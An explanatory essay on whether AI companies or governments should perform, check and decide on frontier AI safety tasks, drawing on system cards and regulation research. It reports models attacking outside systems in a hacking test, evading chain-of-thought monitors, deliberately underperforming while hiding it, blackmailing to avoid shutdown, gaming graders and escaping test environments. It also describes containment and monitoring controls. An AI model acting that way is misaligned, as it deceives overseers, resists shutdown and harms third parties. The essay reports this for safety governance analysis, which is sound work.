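# Which AI safety tasks companies are best placed to perform, and which need government

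## What are the four safety tasks, and who performs them today?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Only a handful of companies, known as developers, train them. Frontier AI safety is the effort to keep these models from doing serious harm, either because someone misuses them or because a model acts in ways that nobody asked for. Developers do most of this work. They shape how a model behaves, test it for dangerous abilities, write the public account of what they found, and run the committees that review it. Governments and independent researchers join in at certain points, usually at a developer's invitation.

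These are quite different kinds of work. A company could be the right body for one and the wrong body for another.

### The four tasks

Safe model design covers everything a developer builds into a model or around it so that it behaves well and resists misuse. Some of this happens in training, and the rest consists of safeguards (measures outside training, such as a filter on the model's answers), security against theft, and limits on who gets access. The measures outside training can make a large difference to what people can do with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products released on 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model). Fable is for everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has some of those safeguards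 relaxed and is for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The task produces a trained model and choices about who may use which of its capabilities.

Pre-release testing, done before customers get access to a model, includes capability evaluations and red teaming. A capability evaluation measures whether the model can do a given thing. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards. Anthropic, for example, ran two long virology tasks in which a model had to design the process of acquiring a pathogen from end to end. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and the company counts a score above 0.80 as notable. From these and other tests, Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. It therefore applied the protections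 it requires at that level, including real-time filters and a bounty programme for people who find holes in them. Someone has to interpret test results, and that can be hard. Two chemistry experts who red-teamed the model rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero.

Capability publication means telling the public or officials what a model can do, including what makes it dangerous. Companies usually do this in a system card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, defines system cards as technical reports on how a company develops, tests and deploys its systems. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model, and the September card runs to more than 200 pages. On a separate schedule, it also publishes a risk report covering all its models.

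A company sets up an internal ethics board to advise or decide on the ethics or safety of its own products. The board's members may be staff, outsiders or directors. The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI reviews safety matters through a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release or require the company to reduce a risk. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring. Kolter added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more data before its final review.

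### The organisations

The main Western developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), and xAI (Grok). Microsoft also trains its own models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests AI models for the US government under agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to longform.social's *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models and studies their risks, and it also depends on developers for access. Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. A year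 earlier, Anthropic said it gave government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development.

Some specialist evaluators work outside government. METR, a non-profit, studies how much work AI systems can do on their own. It tested Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings fitted the company's view that the model falls well short of replacing human AI researchers. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage by models. SecureBio, another non-profit, covers biological risks, and Irregular, a security company, covers hacking.

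This arrangement developed piecemeal. In October 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out nine safety processes. Leading companies had already pledged to follow six of them in commitments to the White House that July. The government did not prescribe any combination of the nine and wrote that the companies would be "best placed to determine their applicability". By the time laws came, the companies had their own frameworks. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) explained how its existing practices lined up with new requirements in California and the European Union. Voluntary pledges have continued alongside the laws, most recently in the White House Accord of September 2026.

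### One release, from training to launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. This is OpenAI's safety framework, its written policy on which risks it tests for, what levels trigger action, and what it will then do. The fullest account of the release is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in which the company describes its own conduct, though the card also includes summaries of what outside testers found.

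The training teams came first. They taught Astra the Model Spec, OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave, using a large and varied set of examples. They also trained it against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for ways to make a model follow malicious instructions. For biology, OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from the filters around it, so that the two layers would be less likely to fail together. No outsiders appear at this stage, and the company itself holds the power to stop. OpenAI used that power when it paused some of its frontier research after the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier OpenAI models misbehaved seriously during difficult hacking exercises. It reports that meeting the stricter security standards it has since set for such work brought great cost and delay.

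OpenAI's own staff were the next to use Astra. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this stage internal deployment, when only a system's developer can use it. The paper expects the most advanced systems to reach this stage first, and found that governance of it was apparently absent. OpenAI did voluntarily govern Astra's internal deployment. The model had to pass a set of alignment tests (tests of whether it stays within the limits people set for it) before employees could use it at all. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. A monitoring system watched for misbehaviour and paged employees who could shut a job down.

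Meanwhile the company was measuring what Astra could do. Internal security experts gave it the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way to break into it. They could supervise for safety but not offer hints or steer the research. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. They asked the model to adapt the attack to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. In another test, it exploited a previously unknown flaw to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system, again within 12 hours.

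On this and other evidence, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. It gave the model the lower rating of High in biology and chemistry. Besides test scores, OpenAI lists outside research, consultation with experts and experience with models already on the market as sources for such ratings. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company slowed the release to add safety testing once it determined that the model might reach the Critical threshold. Because OpenAI accepted that delay, there is little reason to suspect it of grading itself leniently in this case, even though it wrote the definition of Critical, ran the browser test and judged that the result met the definition.

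External evaluators also tested Astra before launch. UK AISI built a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, to see whether Astra would attack systems outside the exercise. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs. Its methods included creating fake identities and inserting malicious code into a simulated open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside systems in 2 of 500 runs. UK AISI warned that Astra often considered in its reasoning whether the environment was a simulation, so it might behave differently on real systems. Another evaluator, Irregular, set 226 hacking challenges. Astra solved 86 of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Four private red-teaming firms attacked the safeguards and found no bypass that met OpenAI's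 criteria for a serious failure.

Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and saw little misbehaviour. It found this only slightly reassuring because the time was short and, at the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's samples included a statement that the model was being evaluated.

These organisations supplied evidence, but OpenAI's account does not say that any of them had a veto. The card's main text does not mention CAISI, although OpenAI has a testing agreement with it, so readers cannot tell from the card whether the American government tested Astra beforehand.

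OpenAI describes the decision in a single sentence of the card. An internal report on the safeguards informed a recommendation by the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, and "OpenAI leadership" then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI names no individual, and the main text doesn't mention the board or its Safety and Security Committee, which could have halted the release. The committee may well have reviewed Astra, but readers can't tell from the card.

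OpenAI also chose what to publish on launch day. It withheld the names of the browser and operating system, and how the attacks worked, because some affected systems might still be vulnerable. The public version of the safeguards report was a summary that left out details that could help an attacker. After publication, OpenAI added a warning on 9 September that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable, and on 22 September it corrected some health-test scores after finding a mistake in the set-up. OpenAI also decided who would get access, announcing shortly before launch that a group of testers would get the most advanced hacking abilities first, with wider access for defenders to follow.

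Government has no fixed place in this sequence, but it intervened with other models in 2026. In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Earlier that month, a US export-control directive led to the suspension of access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were already on the market, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new filter, after CAISI had tested the safeguards with and without it. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both versions of the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

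### Performing, checking and deciding

Arguments about who should test AI models tend to conflate performing a task, checking it and deciding what happens next. Performing a task means doing the work, such as training the model, running the test or writing the model card. Checking means finding out whether someone else did the work properly. Deciding means choosing whether to release, delay, restrict or drop the model. A company may be the best performer of a task and still be a poor judge of what should follow from a bad result, so an argument that it should perform the task is not enough to show that it should also make the decision.

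The same outside body can do different tasks at different times. UK AISI performed a test when it designed and ran its own hacking simulation. CAISI checked Anthropic's design work when it tried out the safeguards on Fable 5. An auditor does another kind of checking. It looks at whether a company follows its own procedures, and may never use the model.

OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This monitoring becomes less useful if a model can control what it writes there. When OpenAI's testers gave models instructions about how to write their reasoning, Astra complied 60.9% of the time in passages of medium length, against 16.1% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers also told the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught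 fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong, while it caught nearly all of the older model's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model ever tried to underperform covertly.

OpenAI therefore reported a bad result about its own product frankly. UK AISI, an outside tester, also got a bad result in its version of the instruction test, where Astra complied 93% of the time, up from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's leadership had to decide how to respond, and they released the model. They argued that the worst results came from tests in which people had told Astra to evade the monitors, and that in other tests it respected restrictions more often than its predecessor. That argument is reasonable, though Apollo's doubts about a model that so often remarks on being evaluated weaken the second point. OpenAI added that it would not accept further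 losses in monitoring "beyond a limit", which it did not state, without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

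## What makes a company or a government better placed to do a safety task?

Most arguments about who should do AI safety work rest on six criteria: access to the model and its training data, skill and computing power, speed, incentive, legal authority, and democratic legitimacy. Some of these favor companies and others favor government, and people who disagree often just weigh them differently.

### Six criteria

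A developer has the model's weights, the training data and the results of every internal test, and it can examine the model at any point in training. Outsiders get what the developer agrees to show them. Apollo Research, for instance, had three days of access to GPT-6 Astra. This access gives the company an advantage, though a contract or a law can give outsiders much of the same access.

Companies also have more of the necessary skill and computing power, at least for now. Finding out what a model can do takes people who know how to get the most out of it and enough chips to run it many times. Companies can also act faster, since a developer can rewrite a test the week a new ability appears, while a government agency may need a consultation and a new budget.

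It is harder to say whether companies or governments have the stronger incentive to do a safety task well. A company gains when customers trust its product but loses when a test delays a launch. Governments exist partly to protect the public, but officials may also want to please a national industry or avoid blame.

Only the state has the legal authority to make rules that bind every developer, including those that promised nothing, and to punish the ones that disobey. A company that promises not to release a dangerous model can later drop the promise.

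Democratic legitimacy matters because someone has to decide how much danger people should accept in exchange for a new model's benefits, and engineers have no special claim to make that decision. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that the public depends on the discretion of a few executives, even when they are trying to be responsible, as Anthropic was when it held back its Mythos model. Voters can at least remove a government, though this is less help to people outside the United States, who live with the risks of American models but can't vote there.

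Applying the six criteria to the four tasks gives a first hypothesis about who should do each one. This hypothesis comes from general principles, and the evidence on each task could overturn it.

| | Safe model design | Pre-release testing | Capability publication | Internal ethics board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Company | Company, unless it shares access | Company | Company |
| Skill and computing power | Company, by a wide margin | Company, by a smaller margin | Either | Either |
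| Speed | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Incentive | Mixed: customers also want a model that behaves | State or outsider: bad results delay sales | State or outsider: bad news can cost sales | State or outsider: the company usually picks the members |
| Legal authority | State | State | State | State |
| Democratic legitimacy | State, on how much risk to accept | State, on what counts as failing | State, on what the public should know | State, on risks to the public |
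| **Who should perform it** | Company | Company and outside testers | Company | Company |
| **Who should check it** | Outside testers | Government or auditors | Government or auditors | Government or auditors |
| **Who should decide when the answer is bad** | Company, above a legal minimum | Government, for the gravest risks | Government, on what companies must disclose | Government, if the company overrules its board on a grave risk |

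### The case for letting companies lead

In a 2018 talk, Jade Leung argued that AI companies should take the lead in governing AI, at least at first. Leung granted that states are the only legitimate political authorities, that only they can pass laws, and that they have a mandate to provide public goods that nobody else will provide. But Leung thought states were ill-equipped for the formative stage, for three reasons. Laws are written as if a technology won't change, so they go out of date quickly. Governments lack the in-house expertise to judge where an uncertain technology is heading, so they tend to either restrict it out of fear or do too little too late. A state's powers also stop at its borders, although the problem is global.

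AI companies have none of these handicaps, in Leung's view. They see new developments first, employ the experts, and already operate across many countries. Leung assumed only that they pursue profit, and argued that this can push them to protect the public. A company that ignores a problem may face costly laws, such as the blanket bans on some biotechnology products. It may also lose customers and employees, and it needs a functioning world to sell to. Leung pointed to the firms that make DNA to order as a precedent. They began screening customers for malicious purposes voluntarily, and screening became US policy a couple of years after most of them had started.

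The claim about ability holds for all companies, careful or careless, but the claim about incentive holds only for some. When answering questions, Leung conceded that some companies plausibly care a lot about safety, while others don't and get away with it. Public pressure also works only on what the public can see. Leung never thought companies were sufficient on their own, and said that outside organisations often have to monitor whether they comply.

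Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, sent to a US government agency in 2023, supports Leung's point about ability. It said that red-teaming talent was "almost exclusively" inside private AI labs. But it also asked the government to require external red teaming before advanced models are released. Anthropic argued that good outside testers had to exist before the law could require them, and it wanted public money for better evaluations.

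Companies have a large lead in AI talent and computing power, though governments could arguably acquire the skill by paying for it. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, where pay is higher than universities can match. Industry's share of the computing power in Epoch AI's supercomputer data rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to figures that Human Progress reprinted. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

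Yet Britain has built a serious testing body inside government. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its scientific leaders have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its Chief Technology Officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team. The institute's August 2026 job advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* describes it as the world's largest and best-funded team devoted to understanding the risks of advanced AI. That is a recruiter's description, but the institute's tests of Astra were plainly skilled work. Chips are less of an obstacle than the ownership figures suggest, because much of the world's AI computing power is not used by the top labs, as Epoch AI also found, and a government can rent some of it. But however much it spends, a government needs the developer's consent or a law to get access to an unreleased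 model.

### Why a company may skip a test that is worth doing

Companies in most industries have reason to make safe products because customers prefer them, courts award damages, and regulators impose fines. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that these pressures are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

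Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer could spend $220 million on further testing and delay to cut the chance of a $50 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected benefit to society is 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million, so the testing is worth doing. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, its own expected saving is $25 million, and a company that looked only at profit would skip the testing. The other nine-tenths of the harm is an externality, a cost of the company's decision that falls on people outside it.

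Stricter liability would raise the company's share of the harm, but the test would pay for itself only if that share reached 88%. The company would then have to expect a bill of $44 billion after a disaster, which few companies could pay. Askell and colleagues note that a company whose losses are capped at what it can pay will give too little weight to the worst outcomes, and that insurers may not be able to cover those outcomes either.

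A reputation for careful testing can benefit a company before anything goes wrong. If careful testing brought in an extra $195 million of profit from customers who would otherwise hesitate, the company would break even. But customers would need to be able to tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one, which is one reason publishing models' capabilities matters.

A regulator could instead fine companies for skipping the test. The fine would have to average more than $195 million per skipped test, so a regulator that caught half the offenders would have to charge more than $390 million. A law could also bar release until the company had done the test, but someone would have to be able to tell a token test from a thorough one. Making the test cheaper would also help, because the company would run it unprompted if it cost less than $25 million. Voluntary testing should therefore be most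 thorough where it is cheap, and weaker where it means a long delay.

Real companies are not quite so focused on profit. Askell and colleagues treat pure profit-seeking as a worst case, since people who work at AI companies often care about the effects of their products. OpenAI, for example, accepted a delay to test Astra. The figures also assume that the company knows the odds, but a developer may be overconfident about its own model, because even the people who build a neural network find it hard to explain what it does.

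### When rivals race

Competition further weakens a company's incentive to do safety work. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, describe a race to the bottom on safety. One company cuts its safety work to move faster, and its rivals cut theirs because they expect to fall behind. The companies end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, but with more dangerous products. Economists call this a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if they cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

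To illustrate this with the invented figures, suppose there are two rival companies and the test itself costs only $20 million. The other $200 million is profit that a company loses to its rival while it waits. If both companies test, neither loses profit to the other, and each spends $20 million to save itself $25 million. If only one tests, it ends up $195 million worse off and its rival gains $200 million. Each company does better by skipping the test whatever its rival does, so neither tests, although each would have gained $5 million if both had. The $200 million only moves from one company to the other, so for each untested model, society gives up a benefit of $250 million to save $20 million.

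Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they do not usually race to the bottom. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. The argument also depends on an advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better by learning from the leader's research and mistakes, and they describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

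Companies could try to solve the problem by agreement. Askell and colleagues expect this to work best when companies trust each other, share large gains from cooperating, would all suffer badly from a general collapse of standards, and have little to lose from a rival's cheating or to gain from their own. But agreements between competitors can conflict with antitrust law, and in a 2023 comment Anthropic asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation are legal. A legal duty on every developer avoids both difficulties, because no company has to trust its rivals or make a deal with them.

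### Regulating companies that know more than the regulator

If companies have the knowledge and governments have the authority, a regulator might make companies regulate themselves and punish them when they do it badly. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) calls one version of this enforced self-regulation. The government requires each company to write safety rules that fit its own business. An agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak, and public interest groups can comment on them. The company then sets up its own independent inspection group, and government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent and tough. Breaking the approved rules is an offence.

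Ayres and Braithwaite thought companies were more "capable" of regulating themselves than governments were of regulating them, but not necessarily more "willing". Braithwaite had seen the difference in ability at the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company. Head office sent about three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. To deal with unwillingness, they would require the head of the inspection group to tell the regulator whenever management overruled the group, and would make it a crime not to.

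The scheme suits large companies that can support an independent inspection group. Small companies need ordinary government inspectors, as do industries where a regulator helps most by carrying ideas from one company to another. Some limits should be national and non-negotiable, such as the limit on dust in coal mines. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that they have no satisfactory answer to the objection that companies will write loopholes into their own rules.

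Enforced self-regulation suits frontier developers well because they are few and large, and they already write their own safety frameworks. An agency would have to approve those frameworks, and each developer's safety team would have to report when management overruled it. The agency would still need enough skill to recognise a weak framework.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studies rules that require companies to study their own risks and plan how to control them, a family that includes enforced self-regulation. A regulator can also tell companies which methods to use, which works when companies are much alike and their technology changes slowly, or set a result they must achieve, which works when the government can measure the result. When neither condition holds, it can use management-based rules. American meat processors, for example, must identify the hazards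 at each stage of production, set limits at the critical points, monitor them and keep records, because inspectors who look at and smell carcasses can't detect microbes. Frontier AI also seems to meet neither condition, since methods change quickly and nobody can directly measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe.

The regulator must then choose whether to require the planning, the follow-through, or both. A company learns its payoff from carrying out a plan only by planning. Without a legal duty, it plans if it expects that payoff to exceed the cost of planning, and follows through if the payoff turns out to be positive. Some companies will therefore do both voluntarily. Others would benefit from following through but don't expect enough benefit to start planning, so the government only needs to require them to plan. Massachusetts imposed only that duty on users of toxic chemicals,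 and about 80% of the plants in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the reductions they had identified. If a company wouldn't benefit from either step, the government must require both, and Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case.

Requiring AI developers to act on dangerous test results, without requiring the tests, can backfire. A company that expects the government to make it act on whatever it finds has a reason not to look, or to hide the results. Such a law would favour the developers that tested least.

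Leaving companies to make their own safety plans works only if the government can catch and penalise those that plan badly, which takes expertise as well as inspectors on site. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant it oversaw, but a 2002 government audit cited by Coglianese and Lazer found that they typically lacked the technical knowledge to judge the companies' plans.

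### Putting the duty on the wrong company

Other companies often adapt a developer's model for hospitals, law offices or banks, and a government might regulate those uses instead of the underlying model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how this can make products less safe.

In the model, a developer chooses how much to invest in the technology's performance and how much in its safety. A specialist then adds more of either and sells the product, and the two companies share the revenue. Before they start, a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, both or neither. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

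In the paper's basic example, each company receives half the revenue, and the cost of a company's safety work is the square of the amount it adds. With no regulation, the developer supplies 0.25 units of safety and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Now suppose a law requires the finished product to reach 0.4 but sets no minimum for the developer. Under the paper's equations, the developer then does best by supplying no safety, because the specialist must reach 0.4 anyway in order to sell. The developer saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.05 in revenue, and total safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Without the law, supplying no safety would have reduced the developer's profit, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25.

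Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum on the specialist backfires in a wide range of cases where costs follow this kind of quadratic formula and both companies would have invested in safety and performance anyway. A minimum on the developer alone never backfires, and suitable minimums on both can leave everyone better off. In the example, a law requiring 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product doubles safety and raises both companies' profits. Both would have liked such a deal beforehand, but neither could trust the other to keep it, like the two rivals in the race.

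The result is an argument against weak rules, since a high enough minimum safety standard for the specialist raises safety even in this model. The model is also much simpler than the industry. It treats safety as a single number, its proofs cover one developer and one specialist with no competitors, and it assumes the specialist can only add safety. In reality, adapting an AI model can damage the developer's safety training. That strengthens the case for placing duties on both companies, because the specialist can undo the developer's work but usually lacks the access and skill to replace it.

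## Can anyone but the developer make a model safe by design?

Laufer and colleagues assumed that a specialist could add safety to a model someone else had trained. Whether that is realistic depends on which layer of the design the specialist works on, because some layers require access to the model's weights and others require only the text it takes in and produces. The six layers of safe design are a written statement of how the model should behave, training towards that behaviour, filters on what goes in and comes out, security for the model's files, containment while it trains, and limits on who gets access.

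### Writing the rules and training them in

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are statements of how a model should behave. Writing one doesn't require access to the model, so a parliament or a panel of citizens could do it. Finding out what kind of statement a model will actually follow is harder and requires experiments.

Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program ran such experiments on Qwen, a family of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, they trained a model on invented memos, reports and blog posts that discussed its rules before training it on examples of good behaviour. In one demonstration, two models learned the same preferences about cheese, but one had been trained on documents that attributed them to pro-American values and the other on documents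 that attributed them to a concern for affordability. The first model then took pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible art and fashion.

Li's team then tried the method on scenarios in which an AI agent learns that it faces shutdown and could resort to blackmail or espionage. The average rate of misbehaviour fell from 54% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 68% to 5% in another. Statements that gave reasons worked better than bare lists of rules. Models given only rules sometimes interpreted them in ways that excused harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible act that a rule forbade. Researchers outside a company could do this kind of work on open models, but only Anthropic can apply the lesson to Claude. Li's team did not test whether the gains survive heavier kinds of training.

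Anthropic had to fix a similar failure in its own Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown in tests with fictional scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In the tests, the model acted on its own with tools such as email. They think it fell back on what it had read about AIs, much of it science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

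Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways to train Claude Sonnet 4 to avoid harmful actions. They tested it in three kinds of scenario, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without extra training, the model took the harmful action 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining in similar scenarios only reduced the rate to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

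The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, with no traps for the AI. Three million tokens (fragments of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of traps, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit the constitution better. The rewriting was a small step but made a big difference. Without it, the rate was 19%.

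Working this out required the model's weights, a training system, and enough computing power to retrain the model repeatedly, so nobody could have done it just by reading about the model. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they worked mostly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, can't rule out dangerous situations that their tests miss, and don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

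### When training rewards the wrong thing

Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader, often another program, scores each attempt. The model may learn to do whatever scores well instead of what its designers want. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards the right things.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. The first copy read that its grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while its developer prefers ordinary loops. The second copy read the reverse. The "grader gap" is the rate at which the first copy writes list comprehensions minus the rate at which the second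 does. If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that obeyed its developer would have a negative gap.

Most of the team work at Apollo Research, and OpenAI gave them snapshots of its o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. It stayed near zero when the documents set other authorities, such as the user and the developer, against each other, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

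The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept that promise far more in the late snapshot than in the early one. To check the method, the team measured a model that Redwood Research, a non-profit, had trained to cheat on its tasks. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

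No customer used these o3 snapshots, so the experiment doesn't show how far the released model had the same fault. But the fault is a design fault that develops during training, and Apollo could look for it only because OpenAI shared the snapshots. Outsiders may soon get a little closer to the design work. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models and whose researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That seems right, and it suggests that an outsider who helps with training more or less joins the developer's team.

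Even the developers don't yet have training they can trust. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This judgement is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since the obvious remedy they tried failed in much the same way. But it suggests that their better methods haven't solved the problem for newer models.

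Lindsey also worries that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, which requires access to the model's weights.

AI may make alignment research less dependent on a few company teams. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on ten kinds of failure, including violations of privacy. For all ten, it found a fix that improved scores on public benchmarks without making the model less capable. A university or government laboratory with enough chips could presumably do the same with open models. But these fixes were measured on known tests, which can mislead. After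 Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on traps like those in its blackmail test, the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. However, Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

### Filters around the model

A filter is the easiest layer for an outsider to supply because a basic one only has to read the text going into and coming out of the model. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model can run its own filter, and so can a cloud company that hosts the model. The developer still has some advantages because it sees attacks on all its customers and can build filters that also read the model's internal activity.

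Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* tested filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet against 10,000 artificial attack prompts. The filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but they also made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and need 23.7% more computing power. A 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describes a system that screens every exchange with a filter that needs little computing power and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Anthropic reported that this system refused 0.05% of requests in real traffic.

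That is a small inconvenience for most customers, but a biologist who works on viruses may have requests blocked by the filter every week, while a novelist may never have one blocked. A service that handled a billion requests a day would still refuse half a million of them, most of which would probably be harmless.

### Theft, escape and access

Filters work only while the model stays on computers the developer controls. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without filters and train away its refusals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 companies' policies cover security for the weights, while only nine set out capability levels that would trigger action.

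The work is large and mostly internal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. Security firms can attack a company's systems to find holes, and intelligence agencies can warn it about spies, but only the company can rebuild its own network.

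A thief may not need the files. In adversarial distillation, someone trains a second model on the first one's output and gets many of its abilities without its safeguards. A model's private reasoning is especially useful for this. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in an internal test, automated attackers extracted this reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones.

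Containment guards against the opposite danger, that the model escapes on its own. Models had escaped from OpenAI's test environments more than once by the autumn of 2026, and a developer can't yet count on a model to behave well during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before employees can use a model for practical work and another before release.

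During training, the model works inside a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what it can do. A virtual machine (a simulated computer) separates the sandbox from the physical computer it runs on, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, so that it finds weaknesses before a model in training does.

OpenAI can also stop a model in the middle of a job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all such research work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job that uses an AI agent needs an approved safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the work is safe enough. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that the number is still valid each time the job requests output. If someone cancels the number, the output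 stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job stops. OpenAI put this check in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs.

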